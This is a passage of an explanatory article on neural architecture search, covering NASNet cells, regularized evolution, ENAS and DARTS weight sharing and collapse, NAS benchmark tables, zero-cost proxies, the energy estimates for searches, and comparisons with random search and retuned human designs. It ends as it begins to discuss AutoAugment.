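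Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, a post on Google's research blog, noted that the cell multiplies two signals at a point where human designs usually don't. Other researchers had recently proposed a simpler form of the same idea, with an argument for why it makes training more stable. So the search had found something useful that was not standard practice, though Zoph and Le had supplied all the building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and a few common functions.

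White and colleagues say the CIFAR-10 search took two weeks, while Elsken and colleagues say it took three to four. The best source is probably *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), since Zoph and Le were both among its authors. It gives 28 days on 800 GPUs, which is 22,400 GPU-days, or 61 years on a single GPU. The paper's footnote gives the figure as 22,400 "GPU-hours", but this must be a slip, because 800 GPUs would use that many hours in little more than a day. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives the same number in GPU-days.

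### Searching for a cell instead of a whole network

The search took too much computation to run on a large dataset. The standard test for image classifiers was ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 60,000 in ten classes for CIFAR-10. Its photographs are also much larger, so a network designed for CIFAR-10 can't be used on ImageNet without changes.

Zoph and colleagues solved this by changing the search space. They had noticed that the best human designs repeat one small pattern many times. Their program searched only for such a pattern, which they called a cell, and people stacked copies of it into a network. The copies have the same structure, but each has its own weights.

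The controller designed two cells. A normal cell leaves the height and width of the image unchanged, and a reduction cell halves them. Each cell has five blocks, and each block requires five choices. The controller picks two inputs, which can be the outputs of the two preceding cells or of earlier blocks in the same cell. It picks one operation for each input from a list of 13, which includes convolutions and pooling operations. It then chooses whether to add the two results or place them side by side. For example, a block might apply a 3×3 convolution to the output of the previous cell, average small patches of the output of the cell before that, and add the two results.

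This makes 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 choices for the complete design. A 15-layer network in the first search space needed 150, counting each possible connection as one choice. The cell space still contains about 10³⁵ architectures, according to White and colleagues, but the number of choices no longer grows with the network's depth.

People decided everything outside the cells. They set the number of normal cells between reduction cells, the number of filters, and a rule that doubles the filters whenever the image shrinks. To move from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, they kept only the design of the cells, used more cells and filters, and trained all the weights from scratch.

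The search trained 20,000 candidate cells on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs each, using small networks with few copies of the cell. The controller learned as before, except that proximal policy optimisation, a newer and more stable rule, replaced REINFORCE. Zoph's group then fully trained the best 250 candidates and named the top one NASNet-A.

According to the main text of the paper, the search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. The appendix mentions 450 GPUs, and *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) gives 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 1,350 to 1,800 GPU-days. Zoph and colleagues estimate that the new search was about seven times as efficient as the old one, after allowing for faster chips. The use of cells explains only part of this gain, because the new search also trained each candidate for 20 epochs instead of 50.

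A large NASNet-A had an average test error of 2.40% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.56% for the previous record holder, a human-designed network called Shake-Shake. Both used cutout, a training trick that blanks out a random patch of each photograph. Without cutout, Shake-Shake did slightly better, with an error of 2.86% compared with 2.97% for NASNet-A.

NASNet-A classified 82.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.5% for the best published human design. SENet, a human design that was still unpublished, also reached 82.7%, but it needed 42.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 23.8 billion for NASNet-A. A small version of NASNet-A for phones reached 74.0%, about three percentage points more than human-designed networks that used a similar amount of computation. The advantage of the networks found by search was therefore mostly that they needed less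 computation to reach a given accuracy.

Some of the accuracy also came from a training technique that the researchers developed. An existing method, DropPath, switches off random paths through the network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It worked poorly on NASNet until Zoph's group gradually increased the share of disabled paths as training progressed, which improved the results considerably. This change was outside the controller's search space, so the controller could not have found it.

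Cell-based search spaces became the most popular kind, but they restrict what a search can find. Elsken and colleagues warn that even after a search finds a good cell, a person may still have to design the rest of the network by hand. White and colleagues add that fixing the outer structure makes a search less likely to find a highly novel architecture.

### Evolution in place of a controller

A search can also work without a controller by using neuroevolution, the oldest approach to automated network design. For a long time, most researchers doubted that it could match human designs on realistic images.

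Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, using 1,000 networks and 250 machines. Every network started with a single layer and no convolutions, so it classified images very badly at first. Each machine repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the worse one, and copied the better one with a random change, such as an extra convolution or a new skip connection. The copy kept as many of its parent's trained weights as possible and then trained further.

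The best network from five runs misclassified 5.4% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. That is well above Zoph and Le's 3.65%, but evolution started from almost nothing and produced trained networks that needed no further tuning. Selection clearly helped, since the error was 12.7% when Real's group chose at random which networks to copy and delete. Inherited weights helped too, and a run without them ended at 7.8%.

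The following year, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, applied evolution to NASNet's cells. The program first trains 100 random architectures. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population of 100.
2. Take the one with the highest validation accuracy as the parent.
3. Copy its architecture and make one random change.
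4. Train the new network from scratch for 25 epochs, measure it and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network, however good it is.

The program changes, or mutates, an architecture in two main ways. It can give an operation in the cell a different input, or replace an operation with a random one from a list of eight. In 5% of cycles, it changes nothing and trains the same architecture again.

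Choosing the best of a random sample is called tournament selection, and larger samples favour the most accurate networks more strongly. With samples of one, every network would be equally likely to become a parent, while with very large samples, nearly all the new networks would descend from the current best. With 25 draws from 100 networks (the same network can come up twice), the best network has a 1 − 0.99^25 = 22% chance of being in the sample. It stays in the population for about 100 cycles, so on average it would be the parent about 22 times if nothing better comes along.

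Real and colleagues suspected that removing the oldest network, rather than the worst as was usual, helps because training is noisy. A mediocre architecture sometimes gets a high score by luck. If the program removes only bad networks, a lucky one can stay for the whole search and fill the population with its descendants. If the program removes every network after about 100 cycles, an architecture can last only by being copied, and each copy has to score well in a new training run. The program also keeps a record of every network it has tested, so it can still return a good one that it has removed.

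Tests supported this explanation. In small experiments, removing the oldest candidate gave significantly better results on four of five combinations of dataset and search space. The exception was a set of very short runs on ImageNet. Real's group also built an artificial problem with no neural networks, in which noisy scores were the only difficulty. Removing the oldest candidate was never worse on this problem, and it was clearly better when the problem had many dimensions.

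### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search compared

Real's group then compared evolution with the reinforcement-learning controller from the NASNet work and with random search. All three used the same cells, training code and hardware. The group first tuned evolution and the controller separately, then ran each of the three methods five times, with 20,000 networks per run. One run took 450 GPUs about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. Fifteen such runs come to roughly 47,000 GPU-days, about twice as many as Zoph and Le's original search used.

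Evolution improved fastest, reaching half of its final accuracy in roughly half the time the controller needed. By the end, the two were about equally accurate, though the evolved networks needed less computation to classify an image. Random search was slightly less accurate. Elsken and colleagues put its final error on CIFAR-10 at about 4%, compared with about 3.5% for the other two.

The comparison is unusually careful for this field, where researchers often changed the search space and the training method along with the search strategy. Its full-scale runs cover only one dataset and one set of cells. In smaller tests on other datasets and larger search spaces, evolution did at least as well as the controller every time. Evolution is also much simpler, because it has no second network to train and Real's group had to adjust only two settings. The small lead over random search suggests that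 much of the quality came from the NASNet search space, which people had designed.

The best evolved architecture was AmoebaNet-A. At about the same size as NASNet-A, it had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.34%, against NASNet-A's 3.41%, and an ImageNet accuracy of 82.8%, against 82.7%. These differences are too small to mean much. Real's group then enlarged AmoebaNet-A as far as memory allowed, to 469 million weights, over five times as many as before. It reached 83.9% on ImageNet, a record at the time. They didn't enlarge NASNet-A in the same way, so the record is better evidence for the benefit of size than for the evolved cell.

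They also used the search as a source of ideas. In one experiment, they identified which mutations were still raising accuracy late in the search and made more changes of the same kind by hand. The resulting network, AmoebaNet-D, cost $49.30 to train and won a Stanford competition for training an ImageNet classifier to a set accuracy at the lowest cost.

Reinforcement learning has since become rare in architecture search, which White and colleagues attribute to its weaker performance against evolution and Bayesian optimisation. Evolution is still in use, and *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) describes several recent systems in which a language model writes the changes as program code. This loosens a restriction on the older methods. Neither Zoph and Le's controller nor AmoebaNet's mutations could produce a mechanism that their human-designed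 encoding could not express, according to *Consensus-gated Multi-Agent Neural Architecture Search for Seismic Fault Segmentation* (2026).

In 2018, however, the more pressing problem was the amount of computation needed to train every candidate separately. Few laboratories could spare hundreds of GPUs for a week, and researchers were already trying to share weights between candidates.

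## How was architecture search made cheaper, and what did the shortcuts cost?

The searches behind NASNet and AmoebaNet trained each candidate from scratch, measured its accuracy and threw its weights away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* introduced ENAS, which keeps one set of weights for all the candidates. It found a CIFAR-10 cell in 11.5 hours on a single graphics card, compared with about 2,000 GPU-days for NASNet. Other researchers have saved computation by searching with gradients, by predicting accuracy from a small number of trained networks, or by scoring networks before any training. Each shortcut replaces the real validation score with a proxy, so the search can choose the wrong network.

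### One network that contains every candidate

ENAS builds one large network, which researchers now call a supernet, containing every operation and connection that the search can choose. Each architecture is a subgraph of the supernet, with some operations and connections switched on and the rest switched off. In one of the ENAS search spaces, a network has 12 layers, each layer uses one of six operations, and any layer can feed any later one. This space contains 6^12 × 2^66 (about 1.6 × 10²⁹) architectures, but the supernet holds only 12 × 6 = 72 operations. Two architectures that both use a 3×3 convolution in layer five share the same filter weights there.

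The search alternates between two phases:

1. The program trains the shared weights for one pass through the training photographs. For each small batch, the controller draws an architecture, and the training step changes only the weights that this architecture uses.
2. The program freezes the shared weights and trains the controller with REINFORCE, usually for 2,000 steps. The reward is the drawn architecture's accuracy on one batch of validation photographs.

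The search does not train any candidate separately. At the end, the controller draws several architectures, and the program tests each on a single validation batch and trains only the best one from scratch. With cutout, the final network had a test error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for a slightly smaller NASNet-A, whose search used thousands of times more computation.

### Searching with gradients

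ENAS still needs a controller, because picking one operation from a list has no gradient. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller by running all the operations at once and mixing their outputs in adjustable proportions. They treat a cell as a graph in which each node holds an intermediate version of the image and each edge applies an operation. Every operation o on an edge has a number αₒ, and for an input x the edge outputs

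ō(x) = Σ pₒ o(x), with pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′).

The formula for pₒ is called the softmax. It turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Take an edge with three operations, and look at the value that each one outputs for a single pixel:

| Operation | α | Share p | Output | Share × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution | 0.8 | 0.361 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Skip connection | 1.0 | 0.441 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
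| 3×3 average pooling | 0.2 | 0.198 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The edge outputs the sum, 1.14. Because the shares change smoothly with α, this sum has a derivative with respect to each αₒ, equal to pₒ(o(x) − ō(x)). The derivative is 0.31 for the convolution, −0.28 for the skip connection and −0.03 for pooling. If a larger output from this edge would lower the validation loss, a gradient step raises the convolution's α and lowers the other two.

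The whole search is the nested problem from the first section, with α in place of λ: the weights w minimise the training loss L_train, and α minimises the validation loss L_val. Training the weights fully for every value of α would take far too long, so DARTS looks only one training step ahead. It repeats two updates:

1. Move α down the gradient of L_val(w − ξ∇_w L_train(w, α), α), where ξ is the size of the look-ahead step.
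2. Move w down the gradient of L_train(w, α).

Write w′ for the weights after the look-ahead step. By the chain rule, the gradient in the first update is

∇_α L_val(w′, α) − ξ ∇²_{α,w} L_train(w, α) ∇_{w′} L_val(w′, α).

The first term measures the effect of α with the weights held fixed. The second accounts for how a change in α would change the weights. It contains a very large matrix, which DARTS avoids computing by comparing training gradients at two slightly shifted sets of weights. A faster "first-order" version sets ξ to 0, which removes the second term.

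Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect this omission can have with a toy problem that has one weight w and one α, where L_train = (w − α)² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. Full training gives w = α, so the validation loss becomes (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. The first-order version treats w as a constant, so its gradient for α is w − 2, and it settles at α = w = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. With the look-ahead step, the search settles at α = 2/(1 + 2ξ), which equals the correct value of 1 when ξ = 0.5.

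At the end of the search, DARTS turns the mixture into an ordinary network. On each edge, it keeps only the operation with the largest α, whether that operation's share of the mixture is 44% or 99%. On the example edge, this is the skip connection, with 44%. Removing the convolution and the pooling, which together had the other 56%, lowers the edge's output for that pixel from 1.14 to 0.5. DARTS also removes whole edges, since each node keeps only its two strongest inputs. Finally, it discards all the trained weights, stacks 20 copies of the cell instead of the eight used in the search, and trains this larger network from scratch.

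Liu and colleagues compared the resulting cells with earlier ones, using cutout throughout:

| Cell | Search cost in GPU-days | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.12% |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.83% |
| ENAS, eight searches | 4 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, first-order, four searches | 1.5 | 3.00% |
| DARTS, with look-ahead, four searches | 4 | 2.76% |

The DARTS paper trained the AmoebaNet-A and NASNet-A cells with its own code, which makes the comparison fairer than one between published figures. On ImageNet, the DARTS cell did slightly worse, with an error of 26.7% against 25.5% for AmoebaNet-A and 26.0% for NASNet-A. The search times also leave out some work. Choosing the best of the four DARTS cells took another GPU-day and the final training took 1.5, so the whole procedure used 6.5 GPU-days.

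The same experiments confirmed that α has to be trained on separate data from the weights. When Liu's group used all the photographs to train both, the error rose to 3.56% with simultaneous updates and 4.16% with alternating updates.

### Tables of finished networks

To measure how often a shortcut picks the wrong network, researchers must train every candidate in a search space to find the best one. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) did this in *NAS-Bench-101* for about 423,000 cells, training each on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs. This took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips and produced over five million trained networks. Anyone can now test a search strategy by looking up accuracies and training times in the resulting table, which takes milliseconds per network.

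Ying and colleagues trained separately for each run length instead of recording accuracy at several points in one long run. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so accuracy is noisy and agrees poorly with the final accuracy. A search that relies on short runs therefore gets better information if each run has its own complete learning-rate schedule.

NAS-Bench-101 keeps its search space small by limiting each cell to nine connections, but a supernet that contains every connection would exceed this limit. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) provides a smaller table that can also be used to test weight sharing. Its cell has six edges with five possible operations on each, one of which removes the edge. Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 (5⁶) architectures on three image datasets. The table gives each network's accuracy after every epoch, along with its size, speed and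 number of calculations.

Both tables have limits. They use the same training settings for every architecture, even though some may need different ones, and the networks are small. Because anyone can look up the best architecture, Dong and Yang ask researchers not to build rules into their search methods that favour it, such as a limit on certain connections.

### Wrong rankings and collapsed networks

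Dong and Yang ran ten search methods on their table. In every run, DARTS chose a skip connection for all six edges of the cell. Such a cell contains no weights and only multiplies its input by four. The network built from it classified 54.30% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 94.37% for the best architecture in the table. ENAS did about as badly, at 53.89%. Regularized evolution, which used separately trained networks from the table, averaged 93.92%.

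Shared weights can mislead a search because each set of weights is a compromise. A filter in layer five has to work after a convolution in one candidate and after pooling in another, so it suits neither as well as a filter trained for that candidate alone would. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) adds that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge. Sharing also lowers the accuracy of some candidates more than others, which can change their ranking.

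Not all weight-sharing searches have this problem. GDAS, another weight-sharing method, reached 93.61% in Dong and Yang's table. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026), which searched for models that estimate students' knowledge, ranked 50 random architectures under shared weights and again after separate training, and found nearly the same order both times. Dong and Yang also warn that they ran DARTS with settings chosen for a different search space, and that some methods are sensitive to such settings.

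*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) showed that the collapse doesn't require an unusual search space. The study ran DARTS with its original settings on four reduced spaces and three datasets. Three of the spaces contained only operations from the original list and should have been easier to search, but DARTS still filled most edges with skip connections. In the fourth space, the only choices for each edge were a convolution and an operation that replaces the image with random noise. DARTS picked noise for five of the eight operations in its CIFAR-10 cell.

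In these experiments, the supernet's validation loss kept falling while the architectures it produced got worse, which made the failure hard to detect from the loss. Zela's group saw this most clearly in a small space of 81 architectures, all of which they had trained beforehand. DARTS came close to the best one, then moved away from it after about 40 epochs.

They traced the damage to the last step, where DARTS replaces the mixture with single operations. How much this step hurts depends on the curvature of the validation loss around the final α. At a minimum the slope is zero, so moving α a small distance d raises the loss by at most about

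½ λ_max d²,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, or the curvature in the steepest direction. In a flat valley, replacing the mixture changes little. In a sharp one, the mixture may work very well while the nearest ordinary network works badly.

Across 24 architectures from one of the reduced spaces, λ_max correlated with the final test error at 0.867. This correlation doesn't prove that curvature causes the errors, and the final step is often a large move. But Zela and colleagues also measured the drop in accuracy at the final step directly, and it was never large when curvature was low.

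Their simplest remedy tracks λ_max, stops the search when it has risen by more than a third in five epochs, and returns the architecture from before the rise. This improved the average result in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset. In the noise space on CIFAR-10, for example, the error fell from 6.95% to 4.17%.

They recommend a different remedy, RobustDARTS, which is easier to program. It runs four searches with different amounts of regularisation, such as the penalty on large weights, briefly trains the four resulting architectures, and keeps the best. When the searches varied the weight penalty, RobustDARTS beat ordinary DARTS in 11 of the 12 cases. On the full DARTS search space, it made no real difference for CIFAR-10, where its error was 2.95% against 2.91% for ordinary DARTS. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, it cut the error from 20.58% to 18.01%. DARTS was probably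 already well tuned to CIFAR-10, the one image dataset on which its designers had developed it.

Researchers still disagree about how gradient-based search compares with the alternatives. In *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026) conclude from earlier studies that methods based on the two-level formulation generally beat those that sample architectures, in accuracy and speed. Dong and Yang found that sampling methods gave higher accuracy on their table. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid are developing a two-level method themselves, and a survey of published results can't hold the search space and training code fixed, whereas a table does.

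### Predicting accuracy with little or no training

A performance predictor learns from a few hundred trained architectures and then estimates the accuracy of the rest. The model in Bayesian optimisation is one example. Other predictors estimate an architecture's final performance from the first few epochs of its training.

Researchers usually judge a predictor by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictor puts the architectures in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. *YOLO-NAS-Bench* (2026) reports a variant of tau of 0.752 for a predictor of object detectors, which means the predictor puts roughly seven of every eight pairs in the right order. The benchmark uses this predictor in place of a table, because training every detector in its search space would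 take too much computation.

Such figures depend on which architectures are scored. *RiPPLE* (2026), a method that predicts performance from early training, excludes from its main test every architecture whose training the predictor already has data on. According to the paper, this is stricter than the usual practice of scoring the whole table, where already known results can raise the correlation.

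Training-free scores, also called zero-cost proxies, go further and rate a network while its weights are still random. One of them, nwot, passes a batch of images through the untrained network and records which units switch on for each image. It gives a high score when different images produce clearly different patterns. Another, synflow, multiplies the sizes of the weights along each path from input to output and adds up the results, without using any images. Either score takes seconds to compute.

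Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, compared 13 such scores on NAS-Bench-201. On CIFAR-10, nwot had the highest rank correlation with true accuracy, 0.775. But when they simulated a search by training the 200 architectures with the highest nwot scores, none was among the true best 100. Synflow had a lower correlation, at most 0.73, but its top 200 included 22 of the best 100, including the best one.

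A score can have a high correlation and still fail in this way because most of the 15,625 architectures are far from the best. It can rank most pairs correctly by separating bad networks from decent ones, but a search needs to distinguish very good networks from slightly better ones. *From Regression to Inference* (2026) found the same weakness in learned predictors, where a higher overall correlation didn't reliably lead to better choices among the top architectures. Even full training has a milder form of the problem. Dong and Yang report that the correlation between validation and test accuracy falls sharply when they include only the best architectures.

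Training-free scores also need to predict accuracy better than a very simple measure, the size of the network. On NAS-Bench-201, the number of weights alone has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) states that existing scores had not consistently beaten the number of weights or calculations, and proposes a new score that did better in its tests. *InTrain* (2026) notes that many scores work well on one dataset or search space and poorly on another.

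Averaging several scores may not help, because their errors tend to overlap. When Touayouch's group combined all 13, the top 200 again contained none of the best 100. The scores worked much better as inputs to a learned predictor. The group's method, ZAPS, first trains 50 varied architectures. It then fits decision trees that predict accuracy from an architecture's structure and training-free scores, and uses them to choose two more batches of 75 to train, with a bonus for architectures on which the trees' predictions differ. These 200 architectures included 52 of the best 100 on average, compared with 35 for TPE and 27 for regularized evolution. Without the training-free scores, ZAPS found only 31.

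The practical gain was smaller than these counts suggest. On average, the best architecture ZAPS found was 0.05% less accurate, in relative terms, than the true best, compared with 0.11% for regularized evolution. Touayouch and colleagues call NAS-Bench-201 close to saturated. On part of the harder NAS-Bench-101, ZAPS found 32 of the 100 best architectures with 200 trainings, against 18 for TPE. All these training results were looked up in the benchmarks, but in a new search space somebody would have to run the 200 trainings.

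### How much energy did a large search use?

The best-known estimate of the energy used by architecture search was about 88 times too high. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that the search that produced the Evolved Transformer, a language network from Google, used 656 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

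Strubell's group had no access to Google's records, so they multiplied the published number of training steps in the search, about 979 million, by the time a full-size model takes per step. They assumed ordinary graphics processors, a data centre of average efficiency and the average American electricity mix.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues replied in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) with figures of 7.5 megawatt-hours and 3.2 tonnes. Most of the gap arose because the search had trained small proxy models, while the original estimate assumed full-size ones and so overstated the computation by a factor of 18.7. The remaining factor of nearly five came from Google's more efficient chips and data centres. Several of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google, and three of them had written the paper that introduced the Evolved Transformer. They therefore had the best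 information and an interest in a low figure, but the error about model size is a matter of fact.

The 284 tonnes was an estimate for a whole search, which Google needed to run only once, but many readers also took it as the emissions from training one language model. Strubell's group estimated 87 kilograms for a single training run of a large Transformer, the standard design that the search had started from.

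## Does automated search beat random choice and human designers?

A search may produce an accurate network because its strategy is good, because people gave it a search space full of good networks, or because people trained the winner well. Two simple baselines help separate these explanations. Comparing the strategy with random search shows how much it adds. Random sampling draws one candidate and uses it untested, so its average accuracy measures the quality of the search space. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, recommend comparing every new NAS method with both baselines, and complain that many papers avoid doing so.

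### Random search with a fair budget

Early comparisons gave random search very few trials. The ENAS paper tested a single random architecture, and Liu's group compared DARTS with the best of 8 random architectures on language and the best of 24 on CIFAR-10. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much computation as DARTS. It used ASHA, an early-stopping method, to test over 300 recurrent cells on Penn Treebank and over 700 image cells on CIFAR-10, all from the DARTS search spaces.

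| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% (best of ten runs 2.85%) |
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

On the language task, random search with early stopping practically tied with the published ENAS result. On CIFAR-10, its architecture averaged 3.03% error over ten trainings, and the best of the ten reached 2.85%, slightly lower than ENAS's 2.89%. DARTS beat this baseline on both tasks, but by much less than the older comparisons had suggested.

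The fourth row of the table comes from a search that resembles ENAS but draws its architectures at random instead of using a controller. After training the shared weights, it uses them to score thousands of random architectures and trains the best one from scratch. Once Li and Talwalkar adjusted a few settings, it did about as well as DARTS. The results in the table were somewhat lucky, though. A second run on Penn Treebank ended at 56.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92%. DARTS may therefore have had a small real advantage, but it is hard to see what the ENAS controller contributed.

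Human designers also did well on the language task. An LSTM with an improved output layer had a perplexity of 54.4, lower than that of any searched cell in the comparison. Another LSTM reached 56.3 when ASHA tuned only its ordinary settings, about the same as random search over new cells. This tuning took 13 GPU-days, compared with 2 for the random search.

Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers that had introduced NAS methods at three leading conferences since 2018, and found that none was exactly reproducible. Six had released their search code, but none had published the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. A paper can miss this strict standard and still be right. An independent run of DARTS gave an average error of 2.78% on CIFAR-10, close to the published 2.76%. The ENAS result on language was harder to reproduce. Its published cell and code did not give the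 reported perplexity of 56.3, and the same cell reached 58.6 with the DARTS training code.

### How good is a random architecture?

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, used random sampling to measure what search adds. They tested eight NAS methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same search space, and trained both groups with the method's own recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement

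RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r,

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the architectures found by search and Acc_r that of the random ones. A good search space or training recipe raises both numbers, so RI mostly reflects the search strategy.

| Dataset | DARTS | P-DARTS | NSGANet | ENAS | CNAS | MANAS | StacNAS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
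| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.20 | 2.87 | −0.01 |
| Sports | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.05 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 1.48 | 0.05 | −1.53 |
| Flowers | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

The 40 values average about 0.14%, and 13 are negative, meaning the search did worse than an untested architecture drawn at random. Only P-DARTS, a later version of DARTS, beat random choice on all five datasets. Seven of the eight methods beat it on CIFAR-10, where their designers had tuned them, but results on the other datasets were much less consistent.

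RI makes gains look small when accuracy is already high. If random architectures average 97%, a perfect network would have an RI of only 3.1%, and an RI of 0.5% means that the search has removed about a sixth of the errors, which is a worthwhile gain. But high baseline accuracy doesn't explain the negative RI values.

Yang and colleagues drew 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10 to see how much a search could improve accuracy. The worst reached 96.18% and the best 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS accuracy of 97.24% is less than one standard deviation above this mean. The cell that Li and Talwalkar selected from over 700 with early stopping averaged 96.97%, slightly below the mean for the random architectures. The groups used different code, so this comparison is rough, but random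 search may have matched other methods partly because the architectures differed so little in accuracy.

The training recipe affected accuracy more than the search did. Yang's group trained the same eight random architectures with recipes of increasing complexity. The simplest used 600 epochs and no special techniques. The fullest used 1,500 epochs, more filters, cutout, DropPath, automatically chosen image distortions and an extra classifier partway through the network. Accuracy was over three percentage points higher with the fullest recipe than with the simplest, whereas the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. One of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

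Even the list of operations made little difference. Yang and colleagues replaced it with a deliberately inefficient list that included 11×11 convolutions, and 56 random architectures from the resulting search space scored only about 0.18 points lower. They attribute most of the quality to the network's overall structure, which people had designed. So on this benchmark, most of the gain came from the search space and training recipe that people had chosen before the search started.

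With such small differences, chance can easily determine which architecture wins. When Yang's group trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, individual accuracies changed by only 0.13 points on average, but the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48, meaning about a quarter of the pairs changed order. DARTS searches with eight cells and builds the final network from 20, so the group also compared the rankings of 32 architectures at two network depths. Tau was 0.54, and some architectures moved by as many as 18 places. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the depth misleads the search, but the evidence is weak because a new seed alone had reshuffled the ranking slightly more.

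### Older designs with better tuning

Zoph and Le's recurrent cell had been one of the best early results for NAS. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared it with the LSTM from 1997 and with the recurrent highway network, a newer human design. They gave all three the same number of weights and tuned each with Vizier, Google's Bayesian optimisation service. It adjusted the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and several kinds of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With 24 million weights, the best perplexities were:

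| Cell | Penn Treebank | Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Cell found by NAS | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| Recurrent highway network | 62.2 | 75.6 |

Melis and colleagues retrained the best models with different seeds and estimated that a gap of 1.0 was larger than chance would explain. The LSTM's lead on Penn Treebank is just above that, but the LSTM had four layers and the NAS cell had only one. A one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, about the same as the NAS cell's 59.7. On Wikitext-2, a larger collection of text, a one-layer LSTM was clearly better than the NAS cell. The search had chosen its cell for Penn Treebank, so the cell may have suited that dataset in particular, though Melis and colleagues say they would need to test deeper versions to be sure.

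They describe the three cells as closely matched overall. Better tuning also improved the NAS cell, whose perplexity was 64.0 at about this size in the original paper, but it improved the LSTM enough to remove the NAS cell's lead. A program did this tuning too, running about 1,500 trials for one LSTM, so the experiment is also a success for hyperparameter optimisation.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, found something similar for images. They trained ResNet, a human design from 2015, with a recipe close to that of EfficientNet, a family of image networks that grew out of an architecture search. The new recipe alone raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two small changes to the architecture, both by human designers, brought it to 83.4%, so training accounted for about three quarters of the improvement.

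The changes also depended on one another. Training for 350 epochs instead of 90 initially lowered accuracy by half a point, because the network began to memorise its training photographs. Longer training helped only after the researchers added techniques to prevent this. They then had to reduce the penalty on large weights, which raised accuracy by 1.5 points. A comparison that tunes only the new architecture this way will probably favour it even if it is no better.

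Bello and colleagues also changed how the network grows in depth and image size, and called the resulting family ResNet-RS. It rivalled EfficientNet in accuracy but did not overtake it. One of its larger members matched EfficientNet-B6 at 84.0%, while the largest in the comparison reached 84.4%, against 84.7% for EfficientNet-B7. EfficientNet-B6 might have scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher with the same image distortions as the ResNet. Barret Zoph, who helped start the field with the 2016 search, was a co-author.

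### AutoAugment and its simpler replacements

An automated search also chose some of the distortions in these recipes. Developers often rotate, shift or recolour training photographs at random to make the training data more varied, which is called data augmentation. AutoAugment, which Cubuk, Zoph and three colleagues introduced in 2018, used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to choose the distortions. According to *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021), its policies consist of pairs of operations, each with one of 11 probabilities and one of 10 strengths, and the controller's reward is validation accuracy.

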